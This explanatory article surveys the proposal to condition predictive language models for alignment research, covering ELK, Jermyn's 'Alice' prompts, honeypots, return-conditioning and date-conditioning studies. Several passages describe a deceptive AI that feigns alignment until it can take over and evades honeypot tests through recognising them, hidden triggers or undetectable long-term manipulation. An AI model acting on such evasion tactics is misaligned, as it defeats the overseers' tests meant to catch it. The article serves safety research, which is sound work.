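# Conditioning generative models for safe prediction

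## Language models as predictors of the world

Conditioning generative models is a proposed way to get useful work out of a powerful AI system without giving it a goal. A generative model assigns probabilities to possible data, such as texts or images, and can produce new samples according to those probabilities. The proposal is to give the model an invented observation, such as the title page of a research report that nobody has written, and have it predict what would come next. Work on the proposal in 2022 and early 2023 focused mainly on using it for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If a model can predict what good human researchers would write, people could have that writing without waiting for the researchers to produce it.

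### Text as a probability distribution

The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It treats a text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, for any beginning, a probability to each token that might follow. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

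P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar reads "given". The probabilities come from pre-training, in which the model guesses the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really followed becomes more probable. To get text out, a program samples: it draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Prompting means supplying the beginning, so that the model continues a text of the user's choosing. Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards for outputs that people prefer, and it shifts the probabilities that pre-training produced.

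This description doesn't specify what happens inside the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest statement of the proposal, first lists things a capable language model might turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of human characters, and an agent that hides its pursuit of power. The paper then examines another possibility on the list, the predictive model, which is a generative model whose outputs are its best guess at what some real source of data would show.

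Their main argument for taking that entry seriously is that what a person writes depends on where she is, what has just happened to her and whom she is answering. A model that captured only the habits of single authors would therefore lack much of what it needs to predict them. They argue that a highly capable model has to represent the author's world as well, but they do not expect it to simulate the whole planet. Detail about an author's immediate surroundings improves the next guess far more than detail about distant events, so the model should represent the surroundings finely and distant events coarsely. All this is reasoning about what would predict well, not a finding from inside a network, and in January 2023 the paper called the models of the day only "plausibly well-described" in this way.

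### The data source

In this view, the model contains something like a network of hidden variables for aspects of the world, plus a part that represents how the world turns into data. In a model that predicts video, this part represents a camera. In a language model, it represents a longer chain in which people write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, a scraper collects part of it, a filter discards some of what was collected, and software splits the rest into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this whole chain the model's "camera", though "data source" is a plainer name.

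A good predictor has to represent the data source as well as the world, because what gets written down differs from what happens. A model that predicts medical journals must reflect both how often treatments fail and how rarely journals publish those failures. The data source also limits the model's usefulness, since no prompt can elicit a fact that could never leave a trace in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set this limit aside by imagining data sources as broad as necessary, even including a camera pointed at an alignment researcher's desk. They reason that people who can build such a camera can also add its footage to the training data.

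When the model receives the beginning of a text, it infers which hidden states of the world would most likely have produced it, then predicts what those states would produce next. If a letter opens by thanking a surgeon, for example, the writer has probably had a recent operation, so a paragraph about recovery is likely to follow. Conditioning relies on this inference, but the model may infer a different cause from the one the prompt's writer had in mind.

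### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration of the gap between what a data source shows and what is true. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The AI that operates the actuators is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to copy their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage scores well. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

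Suppose some sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. For example, the predictor's internal variables might give 90% probability to the diamond resting on its pedestal, 8% to the thief and the screen, and 2% to a visibly empty pedestal. It then predicts footage of a diamond with 98% probability. The owner cares about the split between the 90% and the 8%, but the prediction doesn't reveal it.

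Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the screen, since otherwise it could not have predicted the picture. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The obvious approach, training a second output (a "reporter") on questions about simple scenes where people are sure of the answers, could produce either of two different reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the footage would believe. If the scenes were labelled correctly, both give identical answers on every training scene and so have the same training loss. When the screen is present, however, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano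 and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera.

In December 2021 they hoped that a year's work would bring significant progress, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. There has been more progress on explaining the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using causal diagrams and proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback during training is correct. In one example, the developers of an AI weather reporter can check its answers about rain and temperature but have no measurement of sunshine. Their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone, and correct feedback on other questions does not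 settle whether the AI will report its own belief or the answer its evaluators would accept. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that such training usually fails, and it leaves open methods that examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. According to the paper, the result applies equally to systems that are not agents, so it also covers a pure predictor adapted to answer questions.

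### What can a predictor do without ELK?

Hubinger and colleagues grant that anyone who lets a predictor choose plans, as in the vault example, will probably need some access to its latent knowledge. But planning is only one use of a predictor, and they ask whether people could use one in any way that is both safe and competitive without being able to read its internal knowledge. They call a model competitive if it is not much harder to build than the alternatives and is good enough at the tasks that matter to lower the overall risk from AI.

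To address this, they explore having the model predict the most useful things that humans would write, preferably humans working in a world without advanced AI. The vault's owner wants a diamond, and footage is only evidence about it, whereas someone who asks for a research paper wants the text itself and can check its arguments. This narrows the gap between appearance and fact but doesn't close it, since a paper can persuade its readers and still be wrong, or its author may intend to mislead them.

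### Why a predictor seemed safer than an agent

Much of the earlier worry about advanced AI concerned agents, systems that choose actions to advance a goal. In the 2010s, writers commonly sorted imagined AIs into three types, which Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates with global warming. An agent sets out to stop it without further instruction, a genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, and an oracle answers a question about how best to stop it. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A capable misaligned agent has a reason to hide its misalignment, because people who noticed would correct it or switch it off. Here, a deceptive AI means a misaligned AI that arranges what people observe to gain influence over them.

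A predictor appeared to avoid the cause of this problem. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) contrasts a generative model, which ranks outcomes by likelihood, with an optimiser, which ranks them by how well they serve a goal. A strong optimiser asked for a large number of paperclips may turn everything within reach into paperclips, whereas a predictive model asked for a scene in which someone ends up with a lot of paperclips describes a trip to the shop, because that is how people usually get them.

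Hubinger and colleagues also require what they call myopia, which means that the model makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions. They also thought that a trained model was more likely to end up pursuing prediction than any other known objective, because prediction is so simple.

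Jose was less sure of that last point. He described the arguments that this sort of training yields a generative model with no hidden optimiser as weak and quite possibly false. He also thought that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might turn a strong language model into an optimiser directly.

But even a perfect predictor can predict an agent. Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that introduces "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and then asks her interview questions. Suppose her answers score well on a set of research tasks. The text is consistent with Alice being honest and able, an overconfident human who got lucky, or an AI that wants to make paperclips and is playing along until it can take over. The third Alice would be dangerous even if the model had no goals of its own, because people would be reading, and perhaps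 acting on, a good guess at what such an AI would write.

Deception can therefore enter in two ways. The model itself might be a deceptive agent posing as a predictor, and ensuring that it isn't is part of what Hubinger and colleagues call inner alignment. Or the model might be a faithful predictor that somebody has asked to predict the wrong thing, which is a problem of outer alignment. (Both terms have other definitions elsewhere, as they acknowledge.) They judged that pre-training was relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internals would cover the remaining risk. They propose conditioning to address the outer alignment problem.

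### How the proposal developed

Alignment researchers developed the proposal in public, mostly in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where they discuss unfinished work. Jose credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2021 described language models as "multiverse generators" because they can sample different ways a text might continue. Jermyn had posted a reply to a question from Evan Hubinger by 18 July 2022, when Jose discussed it in a post. Jermyn turned the idea into concrete prompts, some meant to expose a deceptive Alice and one meant to obtain a textbook from a civilisation that had spent two thousand years on alignment.

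Jose's post of 18 July explained what inner and outer alignment would mean for a model without preferences. On the same day, Johannes Treutlein published a post on training goals for language models, which discussed the awkward case of predictions that influence the events they predict. Jermyn followed on 21 July with a sequel that restricted the original set-up.

On 1 September James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, described conditioning generative models as a strategy for speeding up alignment research and considered how to choose the conditions. In the comments, Jermyn drew out the rule of using the least specific condition that does the job. Lucassen thought the rule was probably right but wanted a more rigorous proof before relying on it. Janus's long essay "Simulators" came out on 2 September. Astral Codex Ten summarized its thesis as that language models such as GPT are simulators,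 which can simulate agents, genies or oracles but are not themselves any of these. The essay gave many readers their vocabulary for the subject, although people were already discussing the strategy.

Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton dated the paper 19 January 2023 and began posting it in instalments on 2 February. It combined the earlier posts into one argument, and its stated aim was to be a definitive reference on what it would take to use predictive models safely while ELK remains unsolved. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. About thirty of the paper's seventy-odd pages cover the choice of conditions and how it can go wrong.

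## Conditioning on observations

Conditioning a model means restricting its predictions to cases where a given piece of data appears. In principle, a program could do this by sampling a huge number of texts and discarding every one that lacks the required passage. When the passage comes at the start, a prompt achieves the same thing with far less computation, because the model only has to continue it. Conditions that don't fit into a fixed opening, such as "a text in which nobody ever turns violent", call for filtering or fine-tuning.

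### Inferring the world behind the text

Let s stand for one possible state of the world, including its history, and o for the observation in the prompt. Before the prompt arrives, the model gives each state a prior probability P(s). Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability, which takes the observation into account:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Here P(o | s), the likelihood, is the probability of the observation if the world really is in state s. P(o) is the same for every state and only makes the posteriors add up to 1. To predict a continuation y, the model averages over the states that remain:

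P(y | o) = Σₛ P(y | s, o) × P(s | o)

A state therefore affects the output if it was reasonably probable to begin with and would have made the observation likely. A network doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues offer it as a conceptual picture of what a good predictor does, and call the first step "back inference".

The result of conditioning on an observation depends on what the model already knows. For example, suppose the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer an earthquake, since even a very good predictor could not have anticipated one. The same prompt would then lead the model to predict a world with a disaster that the prompt's writer never mentioned.

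Causes come before their effects, but later events can be evidence about earlier ones. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. In the same way, a prompt that describes a later event changes the probabilities the model assigns to earlier events.

Conditioning is useful because predicting an observation well can require the model to estimate events that the prompt leaves out. For example, if a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then calls for an observation from a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in between. The worlds it considers are possibilities within its own beliefs and need not exist anywhere else.

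### Observations and facts

A prompt can condition a model only on observations that could come through its data source. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. For example, a user can condition directly on "the camera shows a diamond", but can condition on the fact that there is a diamond in the vault only through observations that imply it.

In the vault example, conditioning on footage of a diamond rules out the visibly empty pedestal. The probability of a real diamond then rises from 90% to about 92%, while the probability of the thief's screen stays at about 8%. Their ratio doesn't change, because both worlds produce the same footage. Only an observation that is less likely when the screen is there would shift the ratio toward the diamond, such as a report that the owner opened the vault and held the diamond, though that report could also be false.

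Hubinger and colleagues ran into the same limit with a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they also labelled the document a technical report from ARC, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The label had made a confident claim more likely, but the researchers could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its prediction of a document that claims to contain one. These were single samples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

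### What a test reveals about Alice

The same arithmetic applies to Alice, the imaginary alignment researcher in *Conditioning Generative Models*, who might be honest and capable, mistaken about her ability, or a deceptive AI. Jermyn gives no probabilities for these possibilities, so the figures below are invented. In this example, almost everyone who claims to be the world's best alignment researcher is mistaken, and Alice then passes a hard test.

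| Kind of Alice | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable and aligned | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 | 83% |
| Confused | 98.9% | 0.001 | 0.000989 | 9% |
| Capable and deceptive | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 8% |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three, 0.010889, gives the posteriors. The test lowers the probability of the confused Alice from 98.9% to 9%, but it raises that of the deceptive Alice from 0.1% to about 8%. The aligned Alice remains ten times as probable as the deceptive one, because the two pass the test equally often.

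More tests of this kind wouldn't help much. If Alice passes a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the probability that she is confused drops to about 0.01%, while the probabilities that she is aligned or deceptive reach 91% and 9%. The probability that she is deceptive stays at about 9% however many more such tests she passes. If a test is so hard that a deceptive AI passes it more often than an honest researcher does, passing makes deception more probable.

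Jermyn's version of the test is a prompt that includes 132 theorems with Alice's proofs. Since the prompt's writer has to supply the proofs, this can't establish that Alice is much better than existing mathematicians. He therefore suggests a prompt stating that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed her solutions. Nobody needs to know the solutions in advance to write this prompt, but it contains only a report that the proofs exist, and an Alice who had already taken over the world could have arranged that report. Jermyn proposes beginning the interview by asking her for some of the proofs, then checking them outside the model. Correct proofs would be evidence of her ability but not of her aims.

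### Honeypots

A condition can separate the aligned Alice from the deceptive one only if it creates a situation in which the two would behave differently. Jermyn proposes honeypot prompts, which place Alice in a world where a misaligned agent would gain by revealing itself.

In his first version, humanity has committed itself to cooperate with any superhuman AI. If an AI completes a certain benchmark, an automated system will hand it all military hardware and manufacturing centres, and will also inflict serious harm on humanity. An aligned Alice would not complete the benchmark, because she would not want to cause that harm, while a deceptive Alice would have strong reason to complete it. The user then prompts the model for observations by people in that world, to see whether Alice has taken over.

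Each sample could involve a different Alice, so a single peaceful sample is weak evidence. Over many samples, the share that ends in a takeover estimates what fraction of the Alices who fit the prompt are openly misaligned.

This test could fail because a capable Alice might find unconditional surrender suspicious. She might also have decided in advance to refuse such offers, so that nobody could use them to screen her out. Jermyn points out that she can't refuse every chance to gain at humanity's expense, because an Alice who did so would be safe in practice. To refuse only this offer, she has to recognize it as a test, so he tries to remove whatever gives it away. In his second version, the leaders of one country make the offer on condition that the AI helps destroy a rival country. The prompt leaves out why they are so desperate, because the model can fill in the most probable reason and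 every added detail is another chance for Alice to notice something odd. His third version states only that opportunities exist which harm humans and benefit the AI, and defines the harms and benefits by long lists joined with "or".

All of this could catch an Alice who seizes power when she sees an easy chance. Jermyn concludes that it can't catch one who has committed to harming people only in ways they would struggle to detect. For example, she might nudge human culture towards making paperclips over a million years, with every step looking like people's own choice. A honeypot also wouldn't catch an Alice who waits for a rare news event, or for a date whose digits hash to a particular value. Simulating her for a very long time might expose some of these triggers, but Jermyn sees no general remedy without tools that show what is happening inside the model. He suspects that such Alices are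 less likely the stranger their plans are, but calls this just an intuition.

As another invented example, suppose nine out of ten deceptive Alices take a honeypot's bait and no aligned Alice does. Among the Alices who leave it alone, the ratio of aligned to deceptive rises from 10:1 to 100:1. But the remaining deceptive Alices are all subtle or patient, so repeating the test doesn't improve the ratio further. Looking for them more closely is also risky, as a commenter on Jermyn's post observed, because it means reading the output of a skilled manipulator.

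### Conditioning is different from intervening

A falling barometer is evidence that rain is coming, unless someone pushed the needle down by hand. Statisticians who study causation write do(x) when someone sets x from outside, to distinguish this from observing x. Conditioning on an observed x changes beliefs about both its causes and its effects, while intervening on x changes beliefs only about its effects, because x no longer depends on its usual causes.

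The writer of a prompt may intend it as an intervention that changes one fact about the world, but the model conditions on that fact, which also affects what it infers about the fact's causes. Suppose the prompt is a news story about a government tripling its spending on AI safety. The writer might imagine the present world with more money in it. The model might instead infer that a serious accident led to the spending, and any research it predicts would then come from a world with the accident as well as the money. In more extreme cases, the inferred cause could be a deceptive AI.

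*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) examines what happens when a system built to predict starts to act. It uses a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, but the records don't show how the expert knew. The model does well as a predictor, since it correctly predicts a prize once it sees the expert open box 1.

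Now the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it copies the expert's overall habits and picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in box 1 and predicts success with certainty:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, whereas P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

The second figure is correct, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call the first inference a self-delusion. The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

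A longer simulated game has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time. A model that conditioned on its own earlier choices settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs. A model that treated its earlier choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism, but with so few runs and no trained language model, it doesn't show how much the mechanism matters in practice.

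### When a model's own output becomes evidence

Sampling feeds a language model's own output back in as input, which can be correct. When a model writes a whole document from a single prompt, the document's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so conditioning on earlier tokens gives a fair sample from the model's distribution over documents. For example, if the imaginary author writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it is reasonable to suppose that the author knows what it serves.

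The difficulty begins when the text has to match something outside it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food AI that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, since the menu has tacos, and the AI agrees. Asked again, it returns to cheeseburgers. It had guessed the first answer without knowing the menu, but its guess then stood in the conversation alongside the customer's correction, as if both came from somebody who knew. If a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂, the two ways of predicting the fourth word generally differ:

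P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

The difference is small when the user's words resolve the model's uncertainty, and large when they leave it open. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn the version on the right if an expert shows it during training, after each of its own moves, what the expert would have done next. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because they don't include the expert's reactions to the model's mistakes or the private knowledge behind the expert's choices. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

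A second difficulty is that a model may recognise its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues had one version of GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, then asked another version who had written it. The second model answered "an AI writer" when the question came after the essay, but named a person called Sophia when the question came before it. One possible reason is that the essay resembled the machine-written articles in the training data. But OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, which may have made it more likely to describe the author as an AI.

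If a model concludes that it is predicting itself, anything it writes next counts as a correct prediction, so the task no longer constrains its output. Improving the model's writing may not prevent it from reaching this conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues thought real text was probably easier to recognise than to produce, since some things are easy to check but hard to create. For example, anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding those factors may be beyond any computer. They preferred a model that would continue every text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it, but were unsure whether training would produce one. They expected AI companies to work on the problem anyway, since a model that predicts only itself is of little use to customers.

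### Selecting for luck

Many useful prompts condition on success, for example by describing a prize-winning paper or a research programme that met its goal. Skill and luck are common causes of success, and the model has to allow for both.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this problem in a simpler form. Around 2019, several groups began to train systems to predict which action came next in a recorded game, given the current situation and the total reward that the player went on to earn, called the return. To get good play, a user asks what a player with a high return would do. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the resulting behaviour as another case of Bayes' rule:

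π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded players took action a in situation s, and R is the return the user asks for. The formula favours actions that often preceded exactly that return, regardless of how well those actions do on average.

In one of their examples, a player can choose between an action that always returns 0.99 and a gamble that has a 1% chance of returning 1 and otherwise returns 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the system always gambles, because the safe action never returns exactly 1, and the system's average return is 0.01. The user could fix this by asking for 0.99 instead, but changing the requested return doesn't always work. In another example, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the recorded choices, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. The two actions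 are equally common among the recorded successes, so asking for success yields the good action only half the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that at each step there is at most a probability ε that chance disturbs the expected result, that the requested return has a probability of at least α in the recorded data, and that a game lasts H steps. Then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

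When chance plays no part, ε is zero and the system achieves what the user asked for. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the requested outcome becomes rarer. The theorem covers games with numerical rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to prompts, but the reasoning behind it does. When a user asks for an outcome rarer than the accidents that could produce it, much of the output will be the result of accidents.

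Their experiments, which used tasks without random events, tested whether systems that condition on return need examples of success. A simulated object had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties, and the recordings came from a mostly random walk that almost never earned a positive return. The systems failed to learn how to earn a positive return. They did much better when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, so the recordings contained more varied evidence of progress.

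*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested how chance affects networks that condition on return. The training data were accurate, but conditioning on a high return selected the lucky games from them. In the paper's gambling game, one action always pays 1 and the other two are gambles. One gamble loses 2.5 on average but pays 1 half the time, so a third of the recorded games that end with a return of 1 contain it. The network scored an average of −0.02 at its best setting, although it could have earned 1 every time by never gambling. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the same method won a little under 60% of games, and giving it twenty times as much data made no difference.

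Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts recorded games into groups that reflect the player's behaviour but carry no information about the chance events. It then conditions on the average return of a group instead of the return of a single game. ESPER earned the full 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of the 2048 games. It needs a reasonably good model of how the game responds to actions, as well as records of failures to average with the successes.

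*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same return-conditioning formula to several kinds of return at once, so that a user can set a target for each. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) looks for improvements to return conditioning that come with guarantees.

How much luck matters when conditioning a generative model depends on what the user takes from the predicted world. A lucky mathematician's proof is as good as a brilliant one's if the user can check it. But a prompt about a research programme that succeeded may produce a plan that fails nine times out of ten, and following it in our world would carry that same risk. Someone whose record was good by chance, like the confused Alice, may likewise answer a new question wrongly. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that conditioning a model on somebody having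 reached a goal gives it no true information about the real situation, because the user chose the goal.

### Choosing the least specific condition

Lucassen's post, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), gives a rule for writing conditions: "Aim for the broadest possible sufficient condition for the outcome you want." Lucassen explains that planning a scenario in detail is a good way to estimate its probability, but that each detail added to the prompt makes the condition less probable. If a prompt contains five unnecessary details, each with a one in ten chance given the rest, the situation it describes is 100,000 times less probable than necessary. The model then has to find a world that explains all five details, and the explanation may be one the writer did not want, such as a deceptive AI.

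Jermyn's last honeypot follows the same rule, since every item joined with "or" makes the condition broader. But a condition also has to be sufficient. Under the invented figures above, Alice passes the hard test only about once in ninety times, but without it she is confused 98.9% of the time. The test is therefore worth including even though it makes the condition less probable, whereas the name of her university probably isn't.

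## Whether the model predicts the present, the future or a fiction

A prompt leaves open where its text came from. Suppose a user wants the alignment research of the next few decades, so she prompts a model whose training data ends in 2026 with the title "Alignment research: a review of the past twenty-five years" and the date 3 May 2050. The model could treat this as any of four kinds of text, only one of which would give her what she wants.

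### Four readings of a dated prompt

The opening could come from a genuine document written in 2050. The model would then have to estimate how the world might develop from 2026 to produce that document, and its output would be its best prediction of what researchers will have found by then.

A document dated 2050 could also be a present-day one with a future date on it, such as a speculative essay. The output would then be what an essayist in 2026 imagines about 2050, so it couldn't contain a discovery that nobody alive in 2026 could make. Similarly, if a prompt describes an achievement without giving a date, the model could predict a present that differs from ours, where somebody has already managed it. That could yield real research, but only research that somebody could plausibly do now.

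The third possibility is that the model predicts fiction, including parody. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work equally well as a serious prompt and as an April Fools' post. The research in a story about 2050 has to sound impressive, whether or not it works. A model is more likely to treat a prompt as fiction if the prompt contains mistakes. For example, it might treat a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics as a scene from an animated film.

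Finally, the model could treat the opening as what it is, a prompt that a user wrote to get predictions from a model. The most likely continuation may then be more of the prompt, so the output might be further instructions or more invented detail about 2050. Even a model that accurately predicts text on the internet could produce this, because the internet contains collections of prompts.

If r stands for the reading and o for the prompt, the model's prediction averages over the readings:

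P(y | o) = Σᵣ P(y | r, o) × P(r | o)

Suppose the model gives 60% to the essay, 30% to the story and 10% to the prompt. About six samples in ten will be essays, and none will be a real review from 2050, however many the user draws. To get one, she has to raise its probability above zero, and whether she can depends on how the model represents its data source. A model that represents data collection as having ended for good in 2026 gives no probability to a document from 2050. But developers sometimes fine-tune a model on data newer than its pre-training data, and a model that represents this possibility might give future documents some probability.

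Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether users should want predictions of the future. A model that predicts only the present won't display an ability that nobody has today, even if the model has it. But the future may contain dangerous AI systems, and predictions of it could include their writing.

### Early tests with dated text

For the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues ran informal tests on a version of GPT-3.5. They showed it excerpts from newspaper articles under different dates and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when the date was in a year without midterms, and a report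 of snow in New York in July. Since the model missed such obvious clues, its rejections of future dates are hard to interpret.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They were only weakly confident that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an example from the paper in which a future date had seemed to improve the model's answer, because further tests convinced them the effect wasn't clearly real.

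*Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) found a similar weakness by changing the publication dates that a model received. The model adjusted the dates in its output but lacked the knowledge needed to adjust the rest, for example that companies report a season's earnings only after the season ends.

These models were far weaker than those of 2026. More recent work has examined how networks represent time internally. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, with different data at each stage, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to tell which stage an item came from. The probes were accurate even on items that were not in their own training data, so the model's internal numbers contained information about how recently it had learned something. That is different from representing when something happened, since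 a model may learn about the Roman Empire and last year's election in the same week of training. The order in which a model learns about events matches the order in which they happened only if developers train it on text in order of date.

### Turning the date back

Whether a prompt can change the date a model answers from is easier to test with past dates than future ones, because people already know what happened. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted models to answer as if they knew nothing after an earlier cutoff date. The test had 675 questions about facts that had changed, 303 about words that had gained new meanings and 689 called "counterfactual", where a later event affects the answer but the question doesn't mention it. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic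 that delayed them to 2021.

Across three models without special training in reasoning, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on counterfactual questions. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the counterfactual questions. The table gives the success rates for one of the two prompts in the study.

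| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on these prompts by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. It also used a stricter measure, which required the correct answer for the earlier date rather than just a changed answer. On this measure, the best success rates on counterfactual questions ranged from 59% to 71% across three models. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its rate from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. The figures depend heavily on the set-up. With the same basic instruction and the more lenient measure,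 GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time in this study and 14% in the earlier one.

A model can give the right answer for 2018 even if later knowledge still affects its probabilities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with 477 forecasting questions and nine models. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any model's training data ended, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known only after every model's data ended. They told every model to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. If the models had followed this instruction fully, they should have forecast both groups about equally well. They did much better on the first group, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% in business but 33% in politics and geopolitics, where the events had received more coverage.

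To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data extended past that quarter, while GPT-5.1's ended before it. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two performed similarly on questions whose answers neither could have known. This supports leaked knowledge as the main explanation.

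Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the leak. More than 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, and the reasoning models, which made the fewest such references, had the larger gaps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such prompts fail because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. It proposes an alternative, TimeSPEC, which uses a separate program to check the date of each claim and then makes the model rewrite its answer using only the claims that pass.

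These experiments gave instructions to chat models, whereas conditioning would show a model a document that seems to come from 2018. A model that predicts old newspapers well might keep to the period better than a chat model instructed to ignore later events. Still, the results are a warning about invented worlds in general, because information about the real world can affect a prediction without appearing in the text.

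### Forecasting real events

Researchers can check predictions about the real future by waiting for the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. In its first results, language models did worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at forecasting.

This design avoids many of the problems that Paleka, Goel and colleagues found in tests on past events (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 still gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Sometimes the question itself gives away the answer. If a researcher in 2025 tested a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a model that knew the year of the test could rule out "yes",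 because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

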